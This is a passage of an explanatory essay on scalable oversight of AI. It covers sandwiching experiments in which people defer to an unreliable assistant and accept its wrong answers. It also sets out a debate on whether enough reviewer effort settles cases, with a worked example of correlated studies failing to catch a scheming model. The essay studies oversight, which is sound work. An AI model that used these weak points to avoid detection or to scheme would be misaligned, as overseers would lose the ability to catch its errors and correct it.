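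Neither a non-expert overseer nor an expert at the frontier can check the answer directly, so both have to look for contradictions, ask for explanations and test the parts they understand. But the non-expert lacks knowledge that other people have, and the AI model has probably learned from those people's writing. At the frontier, the knowledge may not exist yet, and the model's errors may be of a kind that no textbook could correct. The non-expert also usually knows that they are out of their depth, whereas an expert may not notice when their experience stops helping. Researchers could test part of the assumption by repeating the experiment with students, graduates and specialists, each on questions just beyond them. If the false acceptance rate hardly changed between groups, it would be more reasonable to expect a similar rate at the frontier.

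In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version of the experiment. People who answered hard questions after talking to an unreliable AI assistant did better than both the assistant alone and unaided people. The questions came from MMLU, which tests knowledge of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

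In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people were significantly less likely to answer the knowledge questions correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. A replication showed the same pattern. This suggests that some people answered the questions they already knew the answers to and deferred to the assistant on the rest.

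Suppose a person answers the questions they know and accepts the assistant's answer on the rest. If the person knows 30% of the answers, and the assistant is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer, the team scores 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. That is 9 points better than the assistant alone, although the person caught no errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The advantage disappears once the assistant gets right everything the person knows. On frontier items the person knows none of the answers, so this strategy amounts to accepting every output.

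The explanation accounts for only part of the original benefit. The researchers say it doesn't explain the results on the long passages, where people and the assistant may have had different strengths. The evidence is also indirect, since people may have talked longer about questions they found harder.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, using questions chosen to be hard for non-specialists. In the first, 192 people talked to an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, slightly worse than if they had always deferred to the model. Showing them arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

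The second experiment gave people more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an AI answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. Their final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. The AI answers were again right 75% of the time, so accepting all of them would have scored slightly higher. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. The models were old, and *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version, warns that the results are weak evidence about more sophisticated methods of oversight. They do show why a sandwiching study should report accuracy separately for cases where the model is wrong, and should compare every method with simply accepting the model's answers.

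### Whether enough effort settles a case

Random sampling works best if experts can eventually establish the answer for nearly every item in the sample. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris argues that this will often be possible. In the case he considers most central, AI systems take a great many actions, and people could understand any one of them given enough time, but they can't spend that long on every action. A reply to the post gives the example of an AI system that fixes a bug. A reviewer can read the code, the tests and the full record of what the system did, and judge how good the fix is without knowing the best possible fix.

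If Shlegeris is right about most outputs, evaluators can estimate the overseer's error rate across all outputs by spending heavily on a few hundred random cases. He makes an exception for actions so subtle that judging one would cost more than the project's entire budget. But he expects much of the risk to come from early systems that aren't far ahead of people, and he finds it implausible that a dangerous action by one of these systems would still be unclear after the entire budget was spent examining it.

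Bowkis and colleagues focus on the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks described earlier, on which extra effort doesn't produce a reliable verdict. They support better training for judges, clearer interfaces and structured deliberation, but expect these to fall short. Their most difficult case is combining many pieces of evidence into one conclusion. Suppose ten studies look for signs that a model is scheming, and each would miss a scheming model half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false and would make them all miss the scheming if it were, the chance is about one in 10. Reviewers could examine every study at length, find each one sound, and still be far too confident in their conclusion.

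The two positions mostly cover different cases. Shlegeris's argument applies to large numbers of similar outputs that become clear with effort, such as code changes, proofs and the details of experiments. Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies to overall judgements based on that work. An organisation may make only one such judgement per new model, so there is also no large set of cases to sample from.

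They disagree about how much of the work falls on each side. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even apparently crisp tasks contain judgement calls. For example, an AI system that searches another model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for. Shlegeris calls for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, and a random sample is a good place to study this. Evaluators can have separate teams judge the same cases for a day, a week and a month. If the teams still disagree after a month, the evaluators should leave those cases unsettled. Agreement is encouraging, though the teams may share a bias. A few cases with an independent answer, such as a later formal proof or a replication, would help show whether the extra time brought the teams closer to the truth.
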